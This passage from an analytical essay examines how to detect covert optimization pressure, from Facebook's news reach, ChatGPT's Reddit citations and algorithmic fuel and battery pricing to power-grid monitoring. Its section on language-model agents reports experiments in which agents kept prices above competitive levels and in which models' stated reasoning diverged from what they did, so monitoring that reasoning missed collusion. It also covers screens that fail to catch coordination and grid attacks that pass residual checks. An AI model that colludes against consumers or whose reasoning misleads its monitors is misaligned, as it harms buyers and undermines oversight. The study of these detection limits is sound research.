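The 40 news outlets lost reactions even though they posted slightly more, with about 613,000 posts in 2023 compared with 597,000 in 2021. The study also measures reactions per post, so posting less would not in itself lower the figure. Talaga and colleagues checked whether reactions per post moved with the number of posts from week to week, using a model that allowed each week's reactions to depend on the week before because reactions drift slowly. The remaining correlations were at most 0.1 and not statistically significant.

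Facebook's American user base grew throughout, according to estimates from the data company Statista, although its figures after 2023 are projections. The share of Americans who used Facebook for news rose from 28% to 32% between 2021 and 2025.

Surveys found that interest in news dropped by 7–10% in 2021, far too little to explain a fall of 78%. Other social platforms kept sending a fairly stable number of readers to news sites while Facebook sent far fewer. Monthly visitor counts, available for some of the outlets, declined only slightly after a peak at the start of the pandemic.

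These checks make a general loss of interest an unlikely explanation. But they rely mostly on broad totals, so they don't rule out that the people who used to react to news on Facebook had left or grown tired of it.

### Why matching dates proves little

Several changepoints fall near announcements by Meta, but this is weak evidence because there are so many announcements. Talaga and colleagues list 399 of them. They define an algorithmic change broadly, so the list includes rules on bullying and bans on networks of fake accounts, and one announcement can fill several rows.

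The study covers 3,332 days and 399 announcements, so the two weeks around any given date contain an average of 399 × 14 / 3,332 = 1.68 announcements. If announcements fell at random, the chance that a date had none within a week would be e^(−1.68), or 19%. The chance of a match would then be 81%, and about 9 of 11 changepoints would match by luck.

Real announcements come in clusters, which lowers the chance of a match by luck. By the dates in the list, about 70% of the days since the start of 2020 lie within a week of an announcement. Eight changepoints fall in those years, so about six should match by luck, and five do. Some of these matches are plainly meaningless. The 11 April 2022 changepoint comes three days after an entry about private residential information. The 31 October 2022 changepoint, for which the researchers found no clear cause, comes the day before an entry about Meta's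 plans for the midterm elections.

Talaga and colleagues looked for major changes within one to two months of each changepoint and judged which was the most likely cause. They linked eight announcements to six changepoints, attributed four changepoints to American politics alone and left one unexplained. The closest of the eight announcements is 19 days from its changepoint and the furthest is more than 100 days away. Only two fall within the study's range of likely dates for the changepoint.

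The researchers picked these eight announcements from a much longer list after finding the changepoints, which makes the matches weaker evidence. If they had named the eight before looking at the data, luck would produce about three matches among the 11 changepoints, because a random date has about a 25% chance of falling within two months of one of the eight. Since they chose the announcements afterward, nobody can say how many matches luck would produce.

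They had good reasons to work in this order: Meta may roll out a change weeks before or after announcing it, users take time to adjust, and nobody could test nearly 400 announcements one by one. They also considered the direction of each change. The June 2016 changepoint comes nine days before Facebook announced that it would favour friends' posts over those of pages, but reactions to news rose, so they attributed the change to the presidential campaign instead. That is sensible, but if they used the direction of a change to choose its cause, the direction can't also be independent evidence for that cause.

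### What the comparison pages add

The comparison pages provide the best evidence of a cause. A cause that affects all of Facebook, such as a loss of users, should reduce reactions to basketball posts as well as to news, while a change aimed at news should reduce reactions only to news. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design with ratios instead of subtraction. They found that news lost more than half its reactions relative to the other pages in April 2022 and again in mid-2023, while reactions to the other pages did not fall. Both drops came while Meta was extending its policy.

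The design assumes that news and non-news would have changed by the same proportion without the policy, and the four changepoints before 2021 serve as placebo tests. At those dates, the relative change ranged from 0.72 to 1.43 and was never statistically significant, and a joint test found no sign of different trends (p = 0.42). However, the intervals are wide. Even with more than five million posts, the method could detect a drop only if news lost about half its reactions or more relative to other pages.

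BEAST found the changepoints by searching the same news reactions that the researchers then tested, which tends to exaggerate the differences at those dates. But BEAST chose the four early placebo dates in the same way, and the differences there weren't significant. The exaggeration therefore probably doesn't explain the large drops, though four dates are a small sample.

A harder problem is that the policy may have affected the comparison pages. A feed that shows less news shows more of something else, which may have included posts from Netflix or the basketball league. Talaga and colleagues' full estimate divides the fall in news by the rise in other pages, giving 0.22 / 1.78 = 0.12, or an 88% loss. If the policy caused the rise, the estimate counts part of the effect twice, and the 78% fall in news alone is closer to the truth. The April 2022 drop depends heavily on this, since about half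 of it, on the model's logarithmic scale, comes from the rise in non-news reactions.

Comparison pages also can't rule out a different change that helped entertainment and hurt news. One candidate from the researchers' own list is the worldwide launch of Reels, Facebook's short-video format, in February 2022, seven weeks before the April changepoint. Sports leagues and streaming services have plenty of video to post, so a feed with more video could have produced a similar pattern without any policy on news. The study does not test this explanation.

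After Meta dropped the policy, average reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 per post in the news-only analysis. This recovery counts against the video explanation, since Reels remained. However, the data end only five weeks after the announcement, and those weeks include a presidential inauguration. Relative to the other pages, reactions rose by a factor of 1.74, but the interval of 0.83 to 3.66 includes 1 (no relative change), so the rise could be chance.

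Talaga and colleagues also find that low-quality outlets lost the most, at 86%, compared with 65% for the middle group and 79% for high-quality outlets. They take this as a sign that Meta's measures affected untrustworthy sources most. But low-quality outlets also tend to gain the most from elections, and the starting period included one, which would have raised their baseline more than the other groups'.

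On balance, there is strong evidence that a change at Facebook caused news to lose most of its reactions. Meta's policy is the best explanation, partly because Meta said it was reducing this kind of content. The researchers acknowledge that the data alone do not show that any single announcement was the cause.

### Shifts that stay unattributed

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker claim with better data. It uses counts of views and clicks as well as reactions, which Facebook had given researchers with noise added to protect privacy. The study covers 6.3 million web addresses from 1,231 news sites between 2017 and 2020, and identifies two major shifts. In both, the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with moved further apart and the average quality of that news fell, but engagement rose in one shift and fell in the other.

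Fraxanet and colleagues link the shifts to two major updates of Facebook's feed, but they present the updates as context and refer to "potential" algorithmic adjustments. Selective matching is harder with two shifts and two well-known updates than with 11 changepoints and 399 announcements. Even so, a match in time can't show how much of a shift an update caused.

An undisclosed change can also complicate an experiment. In 2020, Facebook made emergency changes to its feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, during an experiment that outside researchers were conducting with the company to study how the feed affects users. Critics later argued that the changes could have affected the experiment's conclusions.

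### Reddit disappears from ChatGPT's sources

In August 2026, ChatGPT began citing the discussion site Reddit much less often, with no announcement of a change. ChatGPT cites the pages it uses when it searches the web, and Reddit had long been among its most frequent sources. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks these citations for marketers. Reddit's share averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August. It was below 1% by 14 August and averaged 0.52% over the next few days, 86% lower than the earlier average.

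Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection was possible, but findings from a second tracking company make that less likely. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) finds that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in three industries fell from 1.94% on 9 August to 0.21% on 16 August. The number of Reddit citations also fell, from 1,408 to 270, so an increase in ChatGPT's total citations does not fully explain the smaller share.

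Brandlight also put the same questions to a frozen version of an AI system, which could not be updated. Its total citations changed by 3.3% over the week, a rough measure of how much the results vary by themselves. This is the closest equivalent in either case to a climate scientist's control run, although one frozen system over one week is a very small sample. ChatGPT's total citations rose by 64.5%, while those of five other AI search services changed by less than 7%.

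Brandlight concludes that the fall in Reddit citations was confined to ChatGPT, but its figures for Google's services cover citations of all sites. According to Axios, Promptwatch found that Reddit citations fell by 11% and 31% in two Google services. The fall may therefore not have been confined to ChatGPT, though it was much larger there.

A change in how ChatGPT searches may not fully explain the fall in Reddit's share of its citations. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Backing Away From Reddit as Reddit Tries to Become OpenAI?* treats this as the cause. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that Reddit's share fell in two steps. It dropped from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range on 8 August and collapsed only on 14 August,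 when the rate of single-site searches had been stable for almost a week.

The first drop in Reddit's share may be due to an increase in searches per answer, which also rose on 8 August, from 1.08 to 1.83. If total citations rose in proportion while Reddit's stayed the same, its share would have fallen from 3.83% to about 2.3% without ChatGPT avoiding the site. This would not explain the change on 14 August.

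OpenAI has given no detailed explanation in any of this coverage and did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. According to *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days*, a blog post by the marketing firm Something Inc., OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit. The software developer Willison (2026) tried but failed to find out whether ChatGPT's hidden instructions now discouraged the use of Reddit. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) states that nobody outside OpenAI knew the cause for sure as of 28 August.

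An earlier fall may have been caused partly by a change at another company. In September 2025 Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations dropped from roughly 10% to 2%. At about the same time, Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. If OpenAI bought search results from companies that used such tools, threads far down Google's rankings would have vanished from ChatGPT without anyone making a decision about Reddit. Klonick and DiResta note that another analysis found this change too small to explain the whole drop and suggested that ChatGPT had also rebalanced its sources.

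Comparisons can at least rule out some causes. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* describes a fall in the number of sources per answer around the release of a new model on 4 March 2026. The number also fell for ChatGPT's other models, so the change was in the search system they share rather than in the new model.

Citations are also a narrow outcome. As *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* argues, they do not measure what a model learned from Reddit in training or how much that still shapes its answers.

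### What separates these cases from covert pressure

Facebook's policy arguably meets the definition of optimization pressure if the system includes the people who ran it. Meta tested ways of reducing political content, checked whether they worked and expanded the ones that did, so it would presumably have acted differently if the results had been different. The pressure was only partly covert, because Meta disclosed the policy but not exactly when each change took effect or how much it would reduce the reach of news.

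From that disclosure, an analyst could predict which pages should lose reactions, which should not, and roughly when. Without it, the analyst would have had to guess which kind of content was under pressure. Testing 20 kinds of page at 11 changepoints means 220 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 11 of them would look significant by chance. The news result would probably still stand out because it was so large, but the analyst would have had little basis for deciding whether a policy on political content or a general move toward video had caused it.

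The Reddit case includes the element that was missing, because an AI system's behaviour changed and nobody told its users. But the case provides no evidence that anything selected for the result. Klonick and DiResta attribute such changes to routine decisions, each of which may be technically sensible, and see no malicious actor behind them. They still consider the changes important because people who rely on the system's answers can neither see nor contest what changed.

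Suppose OpenAI had trained its search system on users' ratings, and the system had learned that answers without Reddit scored better. That would be optimization pressure for higher ratings, and the fall in Reddit citations would be a by-product. If an engineer had instead removed Reddit from a list by mistake, there would be no optimization pressure. Either cause would produce the same collapse in citations on 14 August. To tell them apart, an investigator would need OpenAI's records, or a chance to change what users reward and see whether Reddit citations recover.

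## Markets: pricing software, bidding agents and trading agents

In 2017 some German gas stations began to let software set their prices. Drivers could look up every price, but nobody published a list of the stations that had switched. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore had to infer which stations used the software before they could study its effect on profits in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Theirs is probably the field study closest to a case of covert adoption.

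Vendors describe software that sets a price, observes the resulting sales and adjusts the price. They report that most customers let it run without human intervention. If these accounts are accurate, the software meets the definition of optimization pressure.

### Inferring who had switched

Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government office, which passes them on to apps and websites. In a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, describe how its final version uses these data. The method tracks four behaviours that pricing software should alter: how often a station changes its price in a day, how quickly it reacts to a competitor's change, how strongly it responds to crude oil price shocks, and how strongly it responds to local weather shocks.

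For each behaviour, a statistical test splits the station's record at every possible week and measures how much better two separate models fit the data than one. The week with the largest improvement is the best candidate for a structural break. A new manager might also change one behaviour, so the researchers classed a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four candidate breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software apparently became widely available.

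The four-week rule is less strict than it sounds, because the search finds a best week even for a station where nothing changed. If four such weeks fell at random in a three-year record, the chance of at least two being within four weeks of each other would be 1 − (1 − 12/156)⁴, or 27%. Discarding weak breaks would lower this figure, but overlap between the behaviours would raise it, since a station that changes its price more often will usually react faster too. The clustering in time is better evidence, because one summer makes up about 8% of three years and random breaks would not bunch there.

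A station might also start reacting faster only because its rival adopted the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) considered this in an early draft and noted that in many two-station markets, only one station showed the breaks. Still, nobody can calculate the rule's false-positive rate or power without a list of real adopters.

### Headquarters as an instrument

Stations that adopt software may have better managers than those that don't, and better managers may earn higher margins anyway. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. Assad and colleagues used the decisions of brand headquarters, which can subsidize new technology at their stations. Those decisions were not public either, so the researchers instead used the share of a brand's stations that their test had classed as adopters.

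Suppose 50% of stations adopt the software in brands that support it and 10% in brands that don't, and margins in the first group are 0.4 cents a litre higher on average. If headquarters affects margins only through adoption, the 40-percentage-point gap in adoption explains the whole difference, so adopting raises a station's margin by 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 cent a litre. If the break test misses half of the adopters, the analyst sees adoption rates of 25% and 5% and calculates 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 cents, twice the true effect. False positives spread evenly across brands also inflate the estimate.

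The study's own history suggests that this matters. The final figures differ from those in the 2020 draft and in a second draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021):

| Version | Behaviours tracked | Maximum gap between breaks | Stations classed as adopters | Average rise in adopters' margins | Rise in margins where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 draft | 3 | 8 weeks | 30% | 9% | 28% |
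| January 2021 draft | 3 | 4 weeks | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Final version | 4 | 4 weeks | 20% | 15% | almost 40% |

The last column covers markets with two stations in the drafts and with two or three in the final version. When the share of adopters fell by a third, the estimated effect on their margins rose by two-thirds. We would expect a rise from the example above, but the researchers had also changed the behaviours they tracked, which may have affected the estimate. The final figures are the ones to use, but their accuracy depends on the test that identified the adopters.

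### Where margins rose

Adoption raised margins only at stations with nearby competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. The lack of an effect at stations without competitors is the study's most informative result. Software that merely predicted demand or wholesale costs better should have helped those stations too, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition. It also supports the instrument, since a brand-wide change such as a new loyalty scheme would probably have raised margins there too.

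The stations' behaviour also supports this. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. If rivals match every cut at once, cutting prices brings in few extra customers. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after a whole market had adopted the software, which would fit software that needs time to learn.

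However, matching a price cut does not prove an attempt to punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in a standard pricing model, even a firm that cares only about its current profit matches 29–44% of a rival's price cut. Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or gasoline brand in their study. They also don't know whether competing stations used the same software. Their study provides good evidence of an effect, and the vendors' descriptions suggest selection, but nothing in the study establishes that anyone intended to weaken competition.

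### Later field evidence

Pricing software can lower prices as well as raise them. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that online sellers who adopted automatic repricing tools cut their prices by 17%, and that market prices fell by 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to encourage competitors to follow, and these strategies did raise prices. An analyst who searched only for price increases would have missed the initial fall.

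People may also counteract a pricing algorithm. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let an algorithm set their prices. They repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices, and fewer used it over time. The study found only limited evidence that the algorithm helped them collude.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) had better data on who used which software. The study covers large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, which sell stored electricity when prices are high. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, handle the bidding for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Batteries with the same provider tend to bid alike. That could happen just because the software gives every customer the same forecast, so Eschenbaum tested whether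 each battery's bids served only its own owner.

The test takes a battery that priced some of its power too high to sell, lowers that part of the bid and recalculates the market outcome. Suppose the lower bid would have earned the battery's owner $100 more but cost other owners with the same software $150. The high bid then makes sense only if the software gives the other owners' losses at least two-thirds of the weight it gives this owner's profit.

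In the evening peak, the estimated weight was close to 1, as if the separate owners were a single firm. This happened only where one provider ran more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below that share, the test still had statistical power but found no such effect. Above about 70%, too few separate owners remained to test. In a placebo test, Eschenbaum replaced the real groups with 500 matched groups of batteries from different providers, and none explained the bids as well.

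The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, assuming that all other bids would have stayed the same. The result is stronger than the German one in that it identifies whose profits the bids protected, but it doesn't show whether a provider designed its software to protect those profits. The study depended on unusually good data: every bid at five-minute intervals, a list of who used which software, and market rules precise enough to recalculate the price.

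### Language-model agents in experimental markets

Language models have not set prices for long enough to provide comparable field data, so most of the evidence on whether they coordinate comes from experiments.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many rounds. Two agents instructed to maximize long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one agent maximized only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less of its competitor's price history. It was 36% with three long-run agents but 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Keppo and colleagues see a parallel with the German stations, where margins rose only if all competitors adopted pricing software. A premium that depends on similar agents may be rarer in real markets,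 where firms differ in many ways.

A high price does not prove that agents are coordinating. Struski and colleagues' trading agents missed the competitive price, but some of them settled below it, which would not benefit a cartel of sellers. Tran and Yu argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning that a firm must expect its rivals to respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. To test for this, they copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively or cut its price, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions.

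None of the language-model traders punished a rival unless told to. Some looked like a cartel only because they gave little weight to how easily their orders moved the price. On a scale where 0 is competitive trading and 1 is a cartel, the same pair of Qwen3-8B traders scored −5.10 in a market where orders moved prices a lot and 1.37 in one where they moved prices little. The score therefore reflected the market more than any strategy.

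Among untrained pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 responded to price cuts with anything like punishment, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also trained small models with reinforcement learning. They trained one type of agent against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When paired with a copy of itself, each type typically charged twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not tell the two types apart from prices and profits alone. But agents of the first type ignored price cuts, which made undercutting them profitable. Agents of the second type matched cuts in full, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

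The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behaviour. Several open-weight models wrote of price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes another experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. The survey concludes that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. It also cites a trading experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other.

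Agents can also act alike without any strategy. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes models that behave alike by default from models that do so to coordinate. Default similarity can be large. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.68.

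Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), simulated prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when language-model traders read the same misleading commentary, they mispriced the asset together, so correlation alone is weak evidence of coordination.

### Tests that read one firm's prices

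Much of the research on algorithmic collusion tests whether a firm's prices are higher than they would be under competition. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, proved that this comparison can completely fail to detect collusion, because some profitable coordination leaves each firm's own prices looking exactly as they would if the firm were honest. A test that uses only one firm's price history flags these coordinating firms no more often than honest ones, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate also has 5% power. A longer history does not help, because the evidence is in how the firms' prices relate to one another.

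This limit applies when an analyst compares a single station's margins with a benchmark, but not to Eschenbaum's test, which takes other firms' profits into account. Such coordination may still be detectable by other tests.

Xu and colleagues also measured whether agents built on the same model bid alike. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three sets of instructions, which produced 60 agents, and had them bid in simulated auctions for 200 rounds at each of several settings. They then removed the part of each bid that the auction's observable features could explain and correlated what remained. The average correlation was +0.053 between two agents built on the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) and +0.0001 between agents built on different models.

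The contrast is clear, but the effect is small. A correlation of 0.053 means that the two series share about 0.3% of their variation. The correlation also varied by developer, from −0.05 to +0.17.

The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The figure of 0.053 comes from a temperature of 0.3. Under the same strict analysis, the intervals at the other four temperatures all included zero. The correlation generally weakened as temperature rose, so Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to use a higher temperature.

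The near-zero correlation between different models may not hold for other tasks. Xu and colleagues cite a forecasting study in which the errors of three independently developed models were correlated at 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts become correlated because they all approach the same true answer, whereas a bid has no single correct value.

### Lawful bidders who already move together

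If bidders were otherwise independent, an analyst with enough rounds of data could detect even a small correlation between them. About 2,800 rounds would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053 between two bidders at the usual 5% significance threshold. But real bidders may have high ambient dependence, meaning that they are strongly correlated even without secret coordination.

Xu and colleagues measured it in an auction on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Specialist firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their blocks added to the chain. The bids are public, and each builder keeps the same identity over time. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders.

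A screen for coordination flags pairs of bidders whose correlation exceeds a threshold. For a 5% false-positive rate, only 5% of lawful pairs can exceed that threshold. In this market, that required a threshold of 0.81 even after the researchers removed pairs known to belong to the same operator, and 0.50 after they also removed pairs that bid at the same times. These thresholds are 20 to 32 times what would be needed to rule out chance correlation between independent bidders.

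More data does not lower this floor, because it only estimates each pair's correlation more precisely. Suppose five of 100 lawful pairs of rental firms have price correlations above 0.6, perhaps because they rent cars at the same airports. With one month of prices, an analyst might mistake noise for a correlation of 0.3. With ten years, the noise almost disappears, but any threshold below 0.6 would still flag those five pairs.

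Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 55 pairs that shared at least 3,000 auctions. When they used thirty times as many auctions in the calculation, the correlation expected from chance alone fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the floor, the level that only 5% of the real pairs exceeded, fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. Removing five market-wide patterns did not solve the problem either, because the floor remained at about 0.83 and chance correlations roughly doubled.

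Climate scientists can remove much of the error in estimating natural variability with extra control runs, but in markets the variability itself resembles the signal. One Ethereum operator lawfully runs six identities, and pairs of identities with the same operator had a median correlation of 0.906. A screen for secret coordination would flag such pairs first.

The floor of 0.50 is uncertain. Xu and colleagues could not verify that every pair they treated as lawful was in fact lawful, and any hidden coordination among those pairs would make the floor too high. But some of the pairs they removed for bidding at the same times may be genuine competitors, which would make it too low.

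A larger limitation is that the builders do not use language models to bid. The correlation of 0.053 and the floor of 0.50 to 0.81 come from different bidders in different auctions, and Xu and colleagues connect them by argument. If language-model bidders entered a market like Ethereum's, the correlation from using the same model would be about a tenth of the lowest value in that range, so a screen would have almost no chance of detecting it. But nobody has measured the ambient dependence of a market where such agents bid, and it may be lower or higher than Ethereum's.

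### Counting decision-makers

Because lawful and unlawful coordination can produce the same evidence, Xu and colleagues propose that regulators ask how many independent decision-makers a market contains. Regulators then don't have to guess why two bidders act alike. If one operator or one piece of software controls half of the bids, the market has less competition than its list of participants suggests, regardless of intent.

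They illustrate the idea with the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the participants' shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. Xu and colleagues calculated it from how often each builder had the leading bid:

| How bidders are counted | Units | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
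|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Identities with the same known operator together | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Identities that bid alike also together | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

The market seems to have 15 equal competitors by one count and fewer than four by another.

Correlation is more useful for this purpose than for proving a conspiracy. At a threshold of 0.80, it identified 96% of the pairs already known to have the same operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. But the known pairs came from only six operators, so these rates are uncertain. Without operator records, correlation was unreliable. At one threshold, it split up five identities of a single operator and merged two separate operators.

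The counts also come from a single day, and the records can identify only operators that have won an auction. For AI agents, a regulator would also have to decide whether to count firms or the models and providers they share. Two firms using the same model bid almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.053, whereas the Australian batteries with a common provider bid as if they had a single owner, although their owners were separate.

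### Bids that leave money on the table

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some screens do work on public bids, citing *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022). That paper uses data from Japanese public works contracts, which go to the lowest bidder. A 2021 manuscript of the paper describes about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. In both sets, surprisingly few losing bids were only slightly above the winning bid.

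That gap is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more. Suppose a firm wins 20% of its auctions and could raise all its bids by 1% without winning any fewer. A competitive firm would already have done so, because it would earn more for the same work. The lower bids make sense only if the increase would reduce its chance of winning to 19.8% or less. This holds whatever the firm knows about its rivals and however its costs vary, provided its costs are not negative and the result of one auction does not affect its costs in later ones.

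The screen also covers lower bids. In auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, a 2% lower bid would have raised a firm's chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. A firm with costs of 100 and a bid of 110 could expect a profit of 10 × 0.226 = 2.26. By bidding 107.8, it could have expected 7.8 × 0.662 = 5.16, if its rivals had not changed their bids.

Chassang and colleagues use such missed opportunities to calculate an upper limit on the share of bids that could be competitive. When they considered only a small increase in bids, the limit for Tsuchiura was 87%, with 95% confidence. It fell to 40% when they also considered the 2% cut and tied bids, and assumed that firms charge at least 2.5% above cost. The screen works by comparing each bid with rival bids in the same auction. It needs neither a competitive benchmark price nor a population of bidders known to be honest, so it avoids the ambient floor.

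Real cartel cases support it. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. After the investigations began, the gap around the winning bid disappeared for three of the groups. The exception was the makers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

Chassang and colleagues stress that failing the screen does not prove collusion. Bidders might be making mistakes, although firms that bid regularly and see the results have many chances to learn. Mistakes are harder to rule out for new AI bidders, because in experiments by Struski and colleagues and by Tran and Yu, some language models misjudged their market without coordinating. Before treating a failed screen as a sign of coordination among such agents, an analyst would need to check that the same agents pass it when they bid against unconnected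 rivals.

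## Infrastructure: power grids and other systems with physical laws

Engineers who study a power grid can rely on the laws of physics, whereas tests for collusion depend on assumptions about how competitive firms behave. Engineers can simulate the grid with and without a suspected cause, much as climate scientists use control runs, so infrastructure is probably the easiest setting for methods from climate science. But physics helps much less on the customer's side of the meter, because no equation determines how much power a data center will use or when its equipment will disconnect.

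### Checking readings against one another

Apart from small losses, all the power that enters a substation has to leave it. Suppose the meter on the only incoming line reads 100 megawatts (MW), and the meters on the two outgoing lines read 60 and 46 MW. Each reading has a standard error of 1 MW. The outgoing readings add up to 106 MW, so the three readings can't all be exact.

State estimation finds the physically possible values that best fit the readings. On a real grid it solves for the voltage and phase angle at every node (the "state"), from which the power-flow equations give every other quantity. It picks the state that minimizes

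J = sum of (reading − value implied by the state)² / variance of that meter.

In the example, the best fit is 102 MW in and 58 and 44 MW out, so each reading differs from it by 2 MW and J is 12. The residual test flags the readings if J is too large. Meters that work properly would give a J above 3.84 only 5% of the time here, so at least one meter is probably wrong. Three readings aren't enough to identify which one, but a real grid has many more meters, and the overlapping equations that link their readings can often narrow it down.

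This is nearly the same calculation as the residual test in climate science, but here engineers have good reason to trust the equations, so a failure usually points to a bad reading or an outdated map of the network. A disturbance that is consistent with the physical equations can pass the test, a limit discussed in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026).

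### Detection rates on simulated grids

Researchers have tested many detectors for deliberate interference, mostly in simulation. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) studies false readings sent to the system that adjusts power plants to keep a grid's frequency steady. Its detector caught the false data within 2.4 seconds in all 125 scenarios, even though real demand jumped at the same moment. When the same jumps occurred without false data, the detector raised three false alarms (2.4%), all from large jumps in two or more regions at once. The researchers chose the 125 scenarios, so this rate does not show how often false alarms would occur in an ordinary month.

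Gradual interference is harder to detect. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested detectors on a standard 118-node test grid, setting each to a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector that compares readings with normal patterns of load variation detected 48% of slow ramps, in which the disturbance grew by 0.02 degrees per time step. It raised false alarms on 1.1% of undisturbed data streams, compared with 6.7% for a detector based on changes over time. There were only 90 undisturbed streams, so the first detector raised one false alarm and the second raised six. The first detector's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

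Those two studies concern false data, but coordinated manipulation of demand is closer to covert AI optimization pressure. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on attackers who take over many high-wattage, internet-connected appliances. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) describes a method that could serve as a template for attribution. It uses changes in frequency and phase angle to estimate how strongly an attacker is manipulating demand at each node, much as the climate regression estimates a scaling factor for each cause.

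The method assumes that the attacker controls only a few nodes, so most of the estimates should be zero. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder, but less so for an AI product that thousands of customers have installed. An earlier study, *Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large Scale Systems* (2019), compared detection at false-alarm rates of 5.5% and 0.4%. The detector caught a wide range of attacks every time, but did worse when the shifts were small and scattered at random over a few loads.

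### A data center's rhythm

AI training alternates between heavy computation and lighter phases in which processors exchange data, so a large training site can draw power in a regular rhythm. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) found in simulations that this rhythm can amplify swings between distant parts of a grid. Other loads can also cause such swings. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a May 2026 alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, lists AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force them. Location can help distinguish the two. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the sites of large data centers are known, whereas it was not known which German gas stations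 had adopted pricing software.

Engineers can get the cause wrong even when they know the site and have good instruments. In July 2025 the power on a line in Virginia began to swing by 10–15 MW, repeatedly setting off overload alarms. Another line had just gone out of service, and operators blamed that outage because earlier oscillations in the area had come from controllers that became unstable on a weakened grid.

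In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) investigated oscillations that seemed to start when a power line went out. Using synchrophasors, which are time-stamped measurements of voltage and current, at 30 per second, they traced the oscillations to a 100 MW data center. A 24-hour record showed the same rhythm, one cycle every 2.5 seconds, before the outage. The data center's oscillations had happened to pause briefly just before the line went out, so a short before-and-after comparison made the outage look like the cause. The outage had only concentrated the data center's normal fluctuations on a single line. Mishra and colleagues say that a standard detector, which looks for a rise in oscillation energy, would probably have reported an unstable grid.

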